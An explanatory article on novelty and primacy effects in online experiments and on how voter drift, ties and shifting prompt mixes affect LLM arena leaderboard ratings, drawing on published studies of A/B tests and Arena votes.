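In a product test, a novelty effect makes the treatment effect large at first and smaller as users lose interest. With a primacy effect, regular users at first dislike a change or work less efficiently with it because they are used to the old version, and the treatment effect improves as they adapt.

Microsoft saw a novelty effect on the msn.com homepage when it replaced a button for the Outlook.com website with one that opened the Mail app. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) report that clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the button beside it by 27%, but that the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. They believe that users still expected the website, clicked again when the app opened instead, and tried the next button to see whether it had changed too. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying more people.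 The extra clicks probably came from users who were confused rather than pleased.

Sigerson and colleagues report that notification badges at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. Their closest example of a primacy effect comes from YouTube, which lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Users were watching 0.5% less after three weeks, but by three months they were watching more than users without the change. Habit may not explain all of this, because better recommendations could also have brought people back more often.

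Facebook found the reverse when it removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, and about 0.4% more posts and other items appeared on their screens. After two years, they were less active than other users. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025, when short-term user feedback on GPT-4o did not reliably show what users wanted.

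Novelty effects rarely reverse the decision from an A/B test. Netflix compared results at two weeks and two months in 200 tests and would have made the same decision in 95% of them. Most workshop participants considered novelty effects common but disagreed about how often they change a decision. One platform discards the first few days of data as a precaution.

A company deciding whether to keep a feature mainly needs to know whether its effect is positive. Pinterest's badges raised use at both dates, so the early result had the right sign. People who run a leaderboard also need to know the size of the effect, because a few points can decide which model comes first.

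### Trends that come from averaging

Many apparent novelty and primacy effects are statistical artefacts, as Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) warn in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. Teams at Microsoft often followed a new feature on a chart of its cumulative effect, which averages all results since the start of the test. Suppose a feature has no effect at all, and its first four days happen to go like this:

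| Day | Difference that day | Average so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8% | −0.80% |
| 2 | +0.2% | −0.30% |
| 3 | −0.1% | −0.23% |
| 4 | +0.1% | −0.15% |

The cumulative average rises every day and seems about to cross zero because each new day reduces the weight of the first, which was low by chance. The daily results show no trend after that first day. A team that believes in its feature may mistake the rising average for a sign that users are getting used to it. If all the signs were reversed, the same numbers would look like a fading novelty effect.

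Kohavi and colleagues show a real chart of this kind from an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version, so the true effect was zero. The curve rose for four days and later settled around zero.

Large deviations are normal early in an experiment. If equal numbers of new users arrive each day, the margin of error after one day is about 4.6 times as wide as after 21 days, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of users. When the true effect is zero, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the final 95% range, and the average after two days still has a 55% chance. A team that follows up only the experiments with the most exciting first-day results will see most of those effects shrink, which is a form of the winner's curse.

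A chart of a model's published Arena scores is also cumulative, so it can show the same artefact. Separate weekly scores are noisier, but luck in one week doesn't carry over into the next.

Measurement errors can also create a false effect. Microsoft changed a link on its MSN homepage so that Hotmail opened in a new tab, and recorded clicks rose. Kohavi and colleagues describe a strong novelty effect, with surprised users trying the link several times. But in browsers other than Internet Explorer, most of the increase came from a measurement error. These browsers often cancelled the message that recorded a click when the user left the page. Opening Hotmail in a new tab kept the user on the page, so more clicks were recorded. The lasting effect was still positive, and Microsoft kept the change.

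### Comparing users with different exposure

Kohavi and colleagues suggest analysing new users separately, because they have no habits from the old version. If the treatment effect shrinks among regular users but stays level among new ones, novelty probably caused the early lift. An analyst can also discard the first week of data, since the difference usually settles after that.

Another approach is to plot the treatment effect by the number of days on which each user has seen the change. Sadeghi and colleagues did this for the msn.com test, which made the novelty effect easier to see. But the users who had seen the new button on five days were probably the site's most loyal visitors, who may have responded differently from the beginning. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) discusses this kind of survivorship bias. It also discusses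 unstable cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a browser, because a regular user who deletes them looks like a new user.

*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes a way to search for novelty effects automatically by fitting curves to the daily treatment effects. One curve falls in proportion to 1/t^0.35, which leaves 45% of its first-day value on day ten, and the other falls in proportion to 1/t², which leaves 1%. The method found many novelty effects, most of which the experimenters had not expected. Major changes that encourage users to explore were among the most prone to them. However, the method can't distinguish novelty from other causes with the same time pattern, and some tests that start on a weekend produce a very similar curve.

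Google's researchers solved part of this problem with a different experimental design. They wanted to know whether people learn to ignore search ads when they see too many, or to pay more attention when the ads are good. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain why an ordinary long test can't measure this. Showing more ads immediately changes the number of clicks, and the size of that change varies with the season and with other updates to the site. This variation can easily hide the smaller effect of learning.

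They therefore added a period after the test in which both groups saw the same ads. Suppose one group has seen extra ads for three months and the other has not. When both then see the standard number, the first group clicks on 9.5 of every 100 ads and the second clicks on 10. The pages are the same, so the 5% difference must come from what the first group learned during the test.

This method gives an answer only after the test ends, which can take months. To follow learning as it happened, the researchers also showed the new version each day to a fresh random sample of people who had almost always seen the old one. They compared this sample with the people who had seen the new version since the start. Both groups saw the same version that day but had been seeing it for different lengths of time.

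Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. Later studies use a curve of this kind for the treatment effect as a whole:

effect after t days = γ + α × e^(−βt)

γ is the lasting effect, α is the temporary part and β is the speed at which the temporary part disappears. If β is 1/3, half of the temporary part is gone after about two days. A positive α describes a novelty effect and a negative α a primacy effect.

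In Google's tests, users learned to look at ads more or less often depending on the quality of the ads. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the researchers report that both users and the business benefited. A short test would have favoured more ads, because it would have counted the extra clicks before users learned to ignore the ads.

### Difference-in-differences

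Google's design needs many separate groups of users. Sadeghi and colleagues proposed a method that works with an ordinary A/B test. It compares how much each group has changed since the first period:

learning by period t = (Tₜ − T₁) − (Cₜ − C₁)

T and C are the averages for the treatment and control groups. Suppose the treatment group makes 12 clicks per user in the first week and 9 in the fourth, while the control group makes 10 and then 8. The treatment group lost three clicks, but the control group also lost two, perhaps because a holiday began. Under this method, the remaining loss of one click counts as learning. Applied to the msn.com test, the method showed a statistically significant decline in the treatment effect on total clicks (p = 0.0083).

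The researchers also simulated a 14-day test with a known novelty effect and a true β of 1/3. Difference-in-differences estimated β at 0.339, with a standard error of 0.052. Google's design estimated it at 0.581, with a larger standard error of 2.107 because it divided the same users into 14 groups instead of two.

The method assumes that only learning changes the treatment effect over time. Another of the researchers' own examples shows how this assumption can fail. After an update to a Microsoft application, the treatment group saw a special page about the changes instead of the regular page. Views of the regular page were 5.07% lower than in the control group over the first three days and 1.23% lower by the third week, when the difference was no longer statistically significant. Sadeghi and colleagues count this as user learning. But the special page appeared only the first time each user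 opened the updated application, so the effect would have faded even if nobody had learned anything.

*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) adapts these methods to tests that users join on different days. On any day, a group that joined a week ago can be compared with one that has just joined, and many such pairs differ by the same amount of exposure. The method averages all of these comparisons, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In 100 simulations based on click data from 41,768 users, its 95% confidence intervals were 0.38 wide on average, compared with 0.76 for Google's design and 1.08 for difference-in-differences. Accuracy for the lasting effect improved less, with an average error of 0.13 instead of 0.15 or 0.16.

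Difference-in-differences did worst in the newer simulation because people joined throughout the test and the method ignored everyone who joined after the first day. It did best in Microsoft's simulation, where everyone joined at the start, so it could use all the data.

Simionato and colleagues also simulated an advertising change that drove some users away. Clicks per active user rose in the first week and later returned almost to normal. The change looked harmless by this measure, which excludes users who left, but their departure reduced clicks over users' whole remaining time on the service.

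### New items in recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the songs, videos or products a user sees, handle new items every day, and people often find new items attractive. *Bandits Warm-up Cold Recommender Systems* (2014) cites a 2012 competition, in which the winning program ignored all information about individual users, as evidence that newness alone can strongly attract people.

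Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, tried to measure one source of this attraction. In their model, people are most curious about an item when they know something about similar items but still have something to learn, and this curiosity ends once they watch or buy the item. They added this measure to the recommender of a large Asian video platform and tested it on 516,201 users. The share of recommendations that users clicked rose by 2.75 percentage points, and the increase was larger among people with longer viewing histories. Leaving out regions where the platform was new barely changed the result. The study shows that curiosity can attract clicks, but it doesn't measure how quickly the attraction fades.

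New items can also get a temporary boost from the system that recommends them. In *Breaking the Loop* (2026), Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues report tests on the YouTube Music homepage, each with millions of daily visitors. One test raised the ranking scores of music released in the past week. New releases appeared much more often at first, but the increase disappeared within a few days because other parts of the system reacted to the many unclicked recommendations and ranked the new releases lower again. Listening to new releases did not rise significantly over the two-week test.

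In another test, the ranking model was trained to give more weight to items it was uncertain about. Engagement with music on its first day rose by 4.3%, but the increase over its first seven days was not significant. The lift was greatest for music released that day and shrank as the music aged, because the model became more certain about each release and shifted weight to newer ones. The ranking model caused this decline, but on a chart of the results by age it would look like listeners losing interest in new music.

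A third version, which directly raised the scores of uncertain items, increased first-day engagement by 7.8%. However, adding the uncertainty estimate to the model without using it for ranking had already produced a 5.3% increase, which Ranganathan and colleagues can't fully explain. Much of the 7.8% increase may therefore not come from showing uncertain items more often.

### What carries over to arenas

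Curiosity and extra exposure can both increase a song's clicks, but they affect arena scores less directly. A model's score depends on the share of battles it wins, so showing the model more often doesn't raise its score by itself. Voters also don't choose which models they see in a battle, though curiosity can still affect scores by changing the mix of prompts.

The classic novelty effect also requires people to notice something new and then get used to it. A regular visitor to msn.com saw the same button every day. Arena voters rarely see the same model many times, and they don't learn which model it is until after they vote. If a site draws evenly from a pool of 100 models, each model appears in 2% of battles, and someone who votes 20 times will see a particular model 0.4 times on average. Even if the site shows a new model five times as often, that voter will see it only twice on average.

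A novelty effect could still arise in two narrower ways. Voters may tire of a new style that several models share, even if they don't see any one model often. People may also use a model every day in its own app and recognise its style when they vote, so a first-time voter may be as tired of the model as a returning one. A primacy effect is also possible if people initially prefer the style they are used to.

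An arena can compare first-time and returning voters as Kohavi and colleagues compare new and regular users. Both groups should judge the same pairs of frozen models in the same weeks. Returning voters may differ from first-time voters for reasons other than novelty, so a change in the gap between the groups as a model ages is better evidence of a novelty effect than the gap itself. Returning voters who delete their cookies will be counted as first-time voters, and voters who get bored may leave instead of changing their votes.

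Difference-in-differences also works with models in place of groups of users. Suppose a new frozen model's win rate against a fixed set of opponents falls from 58% to 54%, while an older frozen model's win rate against the same opponents falls from 52% to 50%. The new model has lost two percentage points more than the old one. Subtracting one decline from the other removes the effect of changes that affect both models equally, but not the effect of a change in prompts that suits one of them better.

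Google's design would provide stronger evidence. An arena could withhold a new model from a random half of its voters for a month, then let both halves judge it in the same battles. A difference in its win rate between the halves would show the effect of having seen it before on the arena. But estimating that difference to within one percentage point, or about 7 rating points, would take about 19,000 decisive votes on the new model from each half. By comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 entered Arena's top five with 2,906 votes.

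## Votes on unchanged models, 2023 to 2024

Researchers can also look for drift without an experiment by tracking votes on models that never change. Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu did this with 1,260,967 Arena votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. Over 15 months, voters became much more likely to reject both answers from the same pair of models. But when they chose one of the answers, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the start of that year.

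The researchers wanted to explain why users of almost every popular AI model have complained at some point that it has become lazier or less capable. Sometimes the model has changed. For example, after OpenAI updated GPT-4 in June 2023, users wondered whether its performance had changed, so LMSYS compared the model's two dated versions. But people may also complain because they have come to expect more.

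### Comparing a pair with itself

LMSYS published a record of Arena's battles up to 14 August 2024. For each battle, it lists the models, the vote, the time and some features of the prompt, such as its language and difficulty, but not the text of the prompt or the answers. Chen and colleagues used battles from 1 May 2023 onward, starting two days after Arena added the "both are bad" button. They kept only battles between two frozen models. The frozen models were 33 dated versions, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 models with fixed, published weights. They left out 23 names that could refer to a changing model.

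In their account, a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below the voter's standard:

"both are bad" if max(qₐ, q_b) < r

Here qₐ and q_b are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept. For a fixed pair of models, rejections can rise because voters raise r, or because they look more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers qₐ and q_b. Chen and colleagues call voters "pickier" in both cases. Rejections can also rise because the prompts become harder, a company runs its model with different settings, or the website changes.

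To measure the trend, they fitted this regression:

y = αₚ + β × months + γ × prompt features + error

y is 1 if the voter chose "both are bad" and 0 otherwise. αₚ is a separate constant for each pair of models, and β is the monthly change. Some versions leave out the prompt features.

The constants matter because Arena keeps adding better models. Suppose voters reject both answers from one pair 30% of the time in January and 34% in March. A better pair joins in March, with a rejection rate of 10% and the same number of votes. The overall rate falls from 30% to 22%, although voters have become harsher towards the first pair. The regression compares each pair only with itself, so it estimates a rise of two percentage points a month.

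### Harsher verdicts on the same models

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The standard error of 0.18 points allows for weeks when a news event or a change to the site affected all votes at once. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the share rose by 1.91 points a month. The share of votes that picked a winner fell by nearly as much as the "both are bad" share rose, while the share of ordinary ties barely changed.

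The estimated share for the same pairs was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023. Few pairs lasted the whole period, so this figure comes from linking many pairs that overlapped in time. A surge in traffic in the last week also inflates it. The share of "both are bad" votes jumped on 7 August, and without that week the average rise was 1.56 points a month.

Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The rejection rate rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The later votes came 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average, so the rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month.

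Across the whole platform, this drift was hard to see. The average rating of the models in battles rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024, so a model from the later month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the earlier month. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often, in 19.4% of battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

The regression alone can't show whether voters became stricter about AI in general or tired of each model as it aged. Within a pair, the date and the models' ages increase together, so both explanations predict a rise. The platform-wide figures fit a general change better. If only ageing mattered, the arrival of much better models should have reduced rejections overall, unless the prompts also became harder. The rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month, for pairs that voters judged over at least six months. Part of the effect may wear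 off with age, but most of these were pairs of open models from 2023, so the slower rise could also be particular to them.

### How steady the ranking was

Choosing "both are bad" is an absolute judgement of the answers against a standard, whereas picking a winner is a relative judgement between them. Psychologists have generally found relative judgements more stable. Absolute ratings can drift in either direction. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching improvement in the work.

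The test of relative verdicts used pairs whose ratings differed by at least 20 points and measured how often the higher-rated model won the decisive votes. In 2024 it won 66.5% of them, and this win rate changed by 0.00 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. Over the 7.4 months of data, the 95% interval for the total change ran from −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points. The rejection rate rose by about 14 percentage points over the same months.

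An interval of ±1.9 points sounds narrow, but it is wide for a leaderboard:

| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | Lead on the Elo scale |
|---|---|
| 64.6% | 104 points |
| 66.5% | 119 points |
| 68.4% | 134 points |

The typical lead could therefore have grown or shrunk by about 15 points without the study detecting it. On Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, 15 points separated first place from third. The interval is for an average over many pairs, so individual models could have gained or lost more if their changes cancelled out.

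The record for 2023 is less steady. In the first months, the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 percentage points below its May 2023 level. From December 2023 onwards, it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. A lasting fall of five percentage points equals about 40 points on the Elo scale, far more than the gaps between today's leading models. However, this part of the record rests on few votes and a small set of early models, which is too little data to show why the share fell. Voters may have become less able to tell answers apart, the stronger models may have got worse, or a launch advantage may have faded.

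Even a flat share would not rule out a launch advantage. Suppose every model loses 10 rating points in the months after its release. Two models released in the same week both lose 10 points, so their win rates against each other don't change. When a new model faces an old one, the stronger model's share falls by about 1.3 percentage points if the new model is the stronger one and rises by about the same amount if it is the weaker one, so averaging all these pairs can hide the effect. Chen and colleagues sorted the models in each pair by strength, whereas a test for a launch advantage would sort them by age.

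### How rejections can affect the scores

The rise in rejections can change published ratings even if the split of decisive votes stays the same. Arena's ranking code, which the tutorial *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* reproduces, treats "both are bad" as an ordinary tie, so each model gets half a win. Suppose the stronger model always wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. If 70% of all votes are decisive, it scores 61.7% overall, which gives it a rating lead of 83 points. If the decisive share falls to 56% because voters reject more answers, its score drops to 59.3% and its lead shrinks by 17 points to 66.

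A strong new model's lead could shrink in this way in the months after its release, which would look like a fading launch advantage. Leads between older models would shrink too, so checking them would help reveal the cause. Half-wins also make the scores less sensitive to changes in decisive votes. If the shares of ties and rejections are held at their 2024 averages, the interval of ±15 points narrows to about ±9, which is still wider than the 7-point gap between first and second place in November 2026.

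Counting a tie as half a win makes sense if voters choose ties because two models are equally good. The evidence that they do is mixed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Arena and found that ties were more common when the models were closely matched. Counting ties as half a win for each model reduced the estimated gaps between models. But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* found almost no link between the size of the rating gap and the chance of a draw. The prompt mattered more, and draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts. When voters reject both answers because their standards have risen, their votes are even weaker evidence of equality, because both answers can be unacceptable while one is clearly better.

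### Prompts, settings and the website

Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis with different controls and subsets of votes. Across the 28 versions in their main set of checks, including the original one, the estimated rise ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month. It was statistically significant in all but one. These are some of the results:

| Votes or method | Monthly rise in "both are bad" | Standard error |
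|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Controls for prompt content and conversation | 1.57 | 0.15 |
| Easy English prompts, one turn only | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Frequently repeated prompts | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Models with published weights | 2.12 | 0.29 |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Within periods between major page changes | 2.61 | 0.48 |
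| Within periods between all page changes | 1.03 | 0.31 |

Controlling for the prompts' language, subject, difficulty and length, and for the number of turns, lowered the estimated rise only from 1.71 to 1.57, which suggests that harder prompts did not cause most of it. The rise also appeared in each of the seven most common languages, from 1.52 points a month in Japanese to 3.75 in Korean.

The controls can't capture everything about a prompt, so Chen and colleagues calculated how strongly unrecorded features would have to be related to the trend to account for it. The answer depends on how much of the variation in votes a complete description of the prompts would explain. The recorded features explain 2%. If a complete description would explain 2.6%, the unrecorded features would need to be 36 times as strongly related to the trend as the recorded ones, but if it would explain 10%, they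 would need to be only 2.7 times as strongly related. The most convincing check would use identical prompts, but the frequently repeated ones drew too few votes for a precise estimate and were not all the same.

New hidden instructions or output limits can change how much a frozen model writes, so the researchers also checked answer length for 40 models. Only 8 passed their test for stable length. Answers from Llama 3 70B, whose weights were fixed, grew 5.9% longer each month, even after adjusting for opponents and prompt length. Changes in settings may explain part of the overall trend, since the rise was slower among models with stable answer length. But these models also faced voters at different times from the rest, so the difference between the estimates doesn't measure how much the settings contributed.

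The code for Arena's battle page changed 56 times during the study, and 11 of those changes were major. If a new layout had made people reject more answers, the share of rejections should have jumped when the layout changed. The jumps at the major changes averaged 1.6 points in size, the same as at 36 comparison dates without a major change, and the only two significant jumps were downward. The dates come from the software's public history, and visitors may have seen the changes on different dates, but the share also kept rising between changes.

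### Stricter voters or different voters

The psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge something against a reference level formed by similar things they have experienced, offers one explanation for the rise. Someone who has used better AI models for several months would therefore think less of an answer that once seemed good. A related idea is the "hedonic treadmill", in which improvements raise people's expectations until they are no more satisfied than before.

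Alternatively, Arena's voters may have been different people in 2024. Research on online reviews has found that early buyers tend to like a product more than later buyers do. Arena's first visitors may have been enthusiasts, and more sceptical people may have arrived later. If this were the whole explanation, each person would stay equally strict. By contrast, adaptation-level theory predicts that individuals become stricter, and that newcomers also start out stricter because they have already used better AI elsewhere.

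The researchers tested these predictions with identifiers based on voters' IP addresses. They compared 24,508 identifiers whose votes spanned at least a month with their own earlier votes. Rejections by the same identifier rose by 1.90 points a month, slightly faster than in the data as a whole. When the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this figure is based on only 11,642 votes. A change in who visits the site can't easily explain a rise within the same identifiers.

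Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. This comparison is similar to that of new and regular users in A/B tests. For each month later that an identifier first appeared, its first vote on a given pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". Some of these newcomers may have been returning voters with a new IP address, and several people can share one address. The newcomer result is therefore less secure than the rise within identifiers, which a change in voters could explain only if different people took over the same addresses.

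In any given month, people who had already voted at least ten times on Arena were also 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than those who had voted less. But when the researchers accounted for the number of earlier votes, the rate at which the same identifier rejected both answers still rose by 1.50 points a month, so practice on the site explains only part of the rise.

The researchers also found no evidence that people were harsher immediately after seeing an excellent answer. They could test for this contrast effect because Arena chooses the models in each battle. For each 100-point increase in the rating of the better model in the previous battle, the chance of a rejection in the next vote changed by −0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. When they compared votes from the same identifier, the change was −0.25 percentage points, so voters were slightly milder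 after seeing a stronger model. These results fit a reference level that changes slowly, though the test could include only people who voted again.

These results suggest that the voters changed, but don't show how. Someone who rejects more answers may want better ones or may have learned to spot errors. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to distinguish these explanations. The votes also don't show which other AI models people had used. The average rating of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line over time, so anything else that grew steadily in those months would fit the data about as well. Researchers could test adaptation directly by giving some people stronger AI models and others weaker ones, then asking both groups to rate the same saved answers.

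### Correcting for the drift

Arena can correct for a shared drift without knowing its cause. As in difference-in-differences, it can take the rise in rejections in one model's battles and subtract the rise in rejections in battles between other frozen models over the same months.

Chen and colleagues tested this correction on 18 frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift using only pairs without that model, then subtracted this drift from the votes on the model's own pairs. The test is out-of-sample because a model's own votes don't influence its correction. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models had a significant rise in rejections, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. After it, the average trend was 0.19 points a month, three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

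The correction shows that most of the drift was common to the models. It doesn't show that voters caused the drift, because the correction would also remove the effects of any change in prompts or the website that affected all models equally, and any decline that models share as they age. A company could still use the method to check whether growing dissatisfaction with its model is unusual. The same problem affects absolute labels in training data.

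Frozen models still have to answer new prompts, so the researchers suggest that saved prompts with fixed answers would be a stricter reference. They also suggest asking voters in every battle which answer is better and, separately, whether the answers are acceptable. Voters who now choose "both are bad" would then reveal which answer they prefer.

### Rejections after August 2024

Voters became less likely to reject both answers in battles between Arena's top 25 models, according to Arena's Peter Gostev in the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (AI Engineer, 2026). Before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, voters chose "both are bad" in roughly 17–20% of these battles. The share fell to about 12% after OpenAI released the reasoning model o1, and then to about 9%. For software prompts from people with expert knowledge, it fell from 23.5% in spring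 2024 to 13% in early 2026.

These figures are consistent with the earlier rise because the top 25 models kept changing. Voters may have kept raising their standards while the models improved even faster. Gostev attributes later increases in rejections on some expert tasks to changes in people's expectations and prompts rather than to worse models. Votes cast after August 2024 on the same pairs of unchanged models would show whether voters are still getting harsher.

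## Prompts that change when models and interfaces change

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, controlling for the prompts barely changed the rise in rejections. A change in prompts can still change the ranking, even if the models and voters stay the same, because models have different strengths.

### How the prompt mix moves a rating

Suppose model A is 60 points ahead of model B on coding prompts and 20 points behind on all others. A then wins 58.5% of the coding battles and 47.1% of the rest, so its overall result depends on how many people ask about code:

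overall win rate = coding share × 58.5% + (1 − coding share) × 47.1%

| Coding share | A's overall win rate | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.3% | −12 points |
| 25% | 50.0% | 0 points |
| 50% | 52.8% | 20 points |

Each extra percentage point of coding prompts adds about 0.8 points to A's lead. If their share rose from 25% to 34%, A's lead would grow by about 7 points, as much as the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

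Arena's reweighting doesn't prevent this, because it corrects for how often voters compare each pair of models, not for what people ask. Arena's separate leaderboards for coding and other categories are less affected. On a coding leaderboard, A would stay 60 points ahead even if the share of coding prompts changed.

With three or more models, a single score per model may not fit the results at all. Suppose these are the models' ratings in three categories, each with a third of the prompts:

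| Model | Coding | Writing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1400 | 1200 | 1000 |
| B | 1000 | 1400 | 1200 |
| C | 1200 | 1000 | 1400 |

Model B beats model A in 54% of battles, C beats B in 54%, and A beats C in 54%. If all pairs meet equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit gives the three models the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) makes the general point that when models' strengths differ by category, one score per model may not be enough to reproduce the overall win rates.

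The models also have the same average rating, 1200. If A's coding rating rises to 1430, A has the highest average but still loses 53% of its battles against B, because a large lead in one category adds fewer wins than two moderate deficits take away. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies this problem. If each person compares two models only once on each task, we can estimate the average chance of winning from the votes, but we can't tell which model people value more on average. It may not be the one that wins more often. To find out, we would need the same person to compare the same models several times on the same task. Arena's voters rarely do this. In its data from January 2024, they had cast fewer than three votes each on average.

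### Different rankings for different prompts

In July 2025, Arena released about 140,000 conversations from the previous three months. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes them, and three studies from 2026 used them to rank models separately for different kinds of prompts.

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, compared ten models. Arena labels each prompt with tags such as "code" or "creativity", and their version of the Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a base score plus an adjustment for every tag on the prompt. They also calculated which ranks the votes allow for each model. These are some of the ranks for prompts with a single tag, with the 95% range in brackets:

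| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (2–10) |

Many of the ranges overlap, so much of the apparent order could be chance, but a few differences are clear. For complex coding prompts, which carry several tags, Qwen-Max ranks second, with a range of 1 to 3, and Grok-4 ranks last. For creative prompts, Grok-4 ranks first and Qwen-Max ninth, with a range of 4 to 10. These combined rankings assume that the adjustments for separate tags can be added together. If they are right, Grok-4 would overtake Qwen-Max if Arena's visitors switched from coding to creative prompts.

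Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the prompts behind 135,634 votes into 53 topics by meaning and ranked the models by their win rate in each. They compared each topic's ranking with the overall one using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was over 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage, but only 0.70 for the visible part of websites and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in maths, where it won 138 battles and lost 30.

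Some of this variation is noise. Win rates are less accurate for topics with few votes, which lowers the correlation even if the models' strengths don't differ. Jung and colleagues adjusted the win rates for small samples, but this can't remove the problem entirely.

Noise is a bigger concern in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026), which ranked 52 models by language using 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties. The prompts were in 116 languages. In rankings for separate language families, the five models ranked highest overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places. Grok-4 fell to last place for the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

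Moondra and colleagues also found that rankings for a single language or language family predicted votes much more confidently than the overall ranking did. But they tested each ranking on the same votes they fit it to, and some groups had as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models. A model that won its only two battles in such a group gets an extremely high score. The score gaps were larger for language groups than for random groups of votes, so language probably matters, but the study likely exaggerates how much.

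### What people send to Arena

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), English fell from over 80% of Arena prompts to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025. The paper's figures for all other languages combined, 23.9% at the start and 43.5% at the end, imply a smaller fall, from 76.1% to 56.5%. In mid-2025 slightly more than half of prompts were in English, according to LMArena.

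The share of prompts in Russian grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model does 50 points better against its rivals in Russian than in other languages, this change alone would have added about 7 points to its lead. A model that Arena had retired before then would have missed the gain because it no longer received votes.

Changes to the platform can attract a certain kind of prompt. Prompts in Chinese made up 5–7% of the total in 2023 and 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a leaderboard for Chinese. By January 2025 their share had fallen back to 6.2%. A model that was strong in Chinese and came out in March 2024 would have started with a favourable prompt mix and then lost it.

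Many people also send the same prompts. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to models from Cohere, the lead authors' employer, between November 2024 and April 2025, excluding February. Removing repeated prompts shrank the data by 20.1% on average and by 26.5% in March. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of the question "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?", which many people use to test AI models. More than 1,000 prompts contained only a greeting, such as "hi there". Although the two answers to a greeting often hardly differed, voters picked a winner in 79% of these battles.

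Repeated prompts could favour new models. Once a trick question becomes popular, a company can train its next model to answer it, while older frozen models keep getting it wrong. The cap on very common prompts that Arena introduced in July 2025 limits this effect on the scores.

### A new labeller changed the categories

The subjects of the prompts also seem to have shifted. LMArena compared prompts from before and after 17 April 2025 and found substantially more hard prompts and coding, and less creative writing, maths and "instruction following" (prompts with explicit requirements). In the most recent data, 37% of prompts counted as hard, 26% as coding and 21% as instruction following. A prompt can belong to several categories.

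But Arena had also replaced the language model that labels the prompts, switching from Llama 3 70B to DeepSeek V3. LMArena tested both on a small set of prompts, counting a label as correct if at least two of four larger models chose it. By this measure, Llama found 89% of the instruction-following prompts, but only 57% of its instruction-following labels were correct. DeepSeek found 70% of the prompts, and 89% of those labels were correct.

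Dividing the first percentage by the second shows how many prompts each model labels for every 100 that belong in the category:

| Category | Old labeller | New labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 157 | 79 |
| Hard prompts | 63 | 76 |
| Maths | 112 | 108 |
| Creative writing | 98 | 98 |

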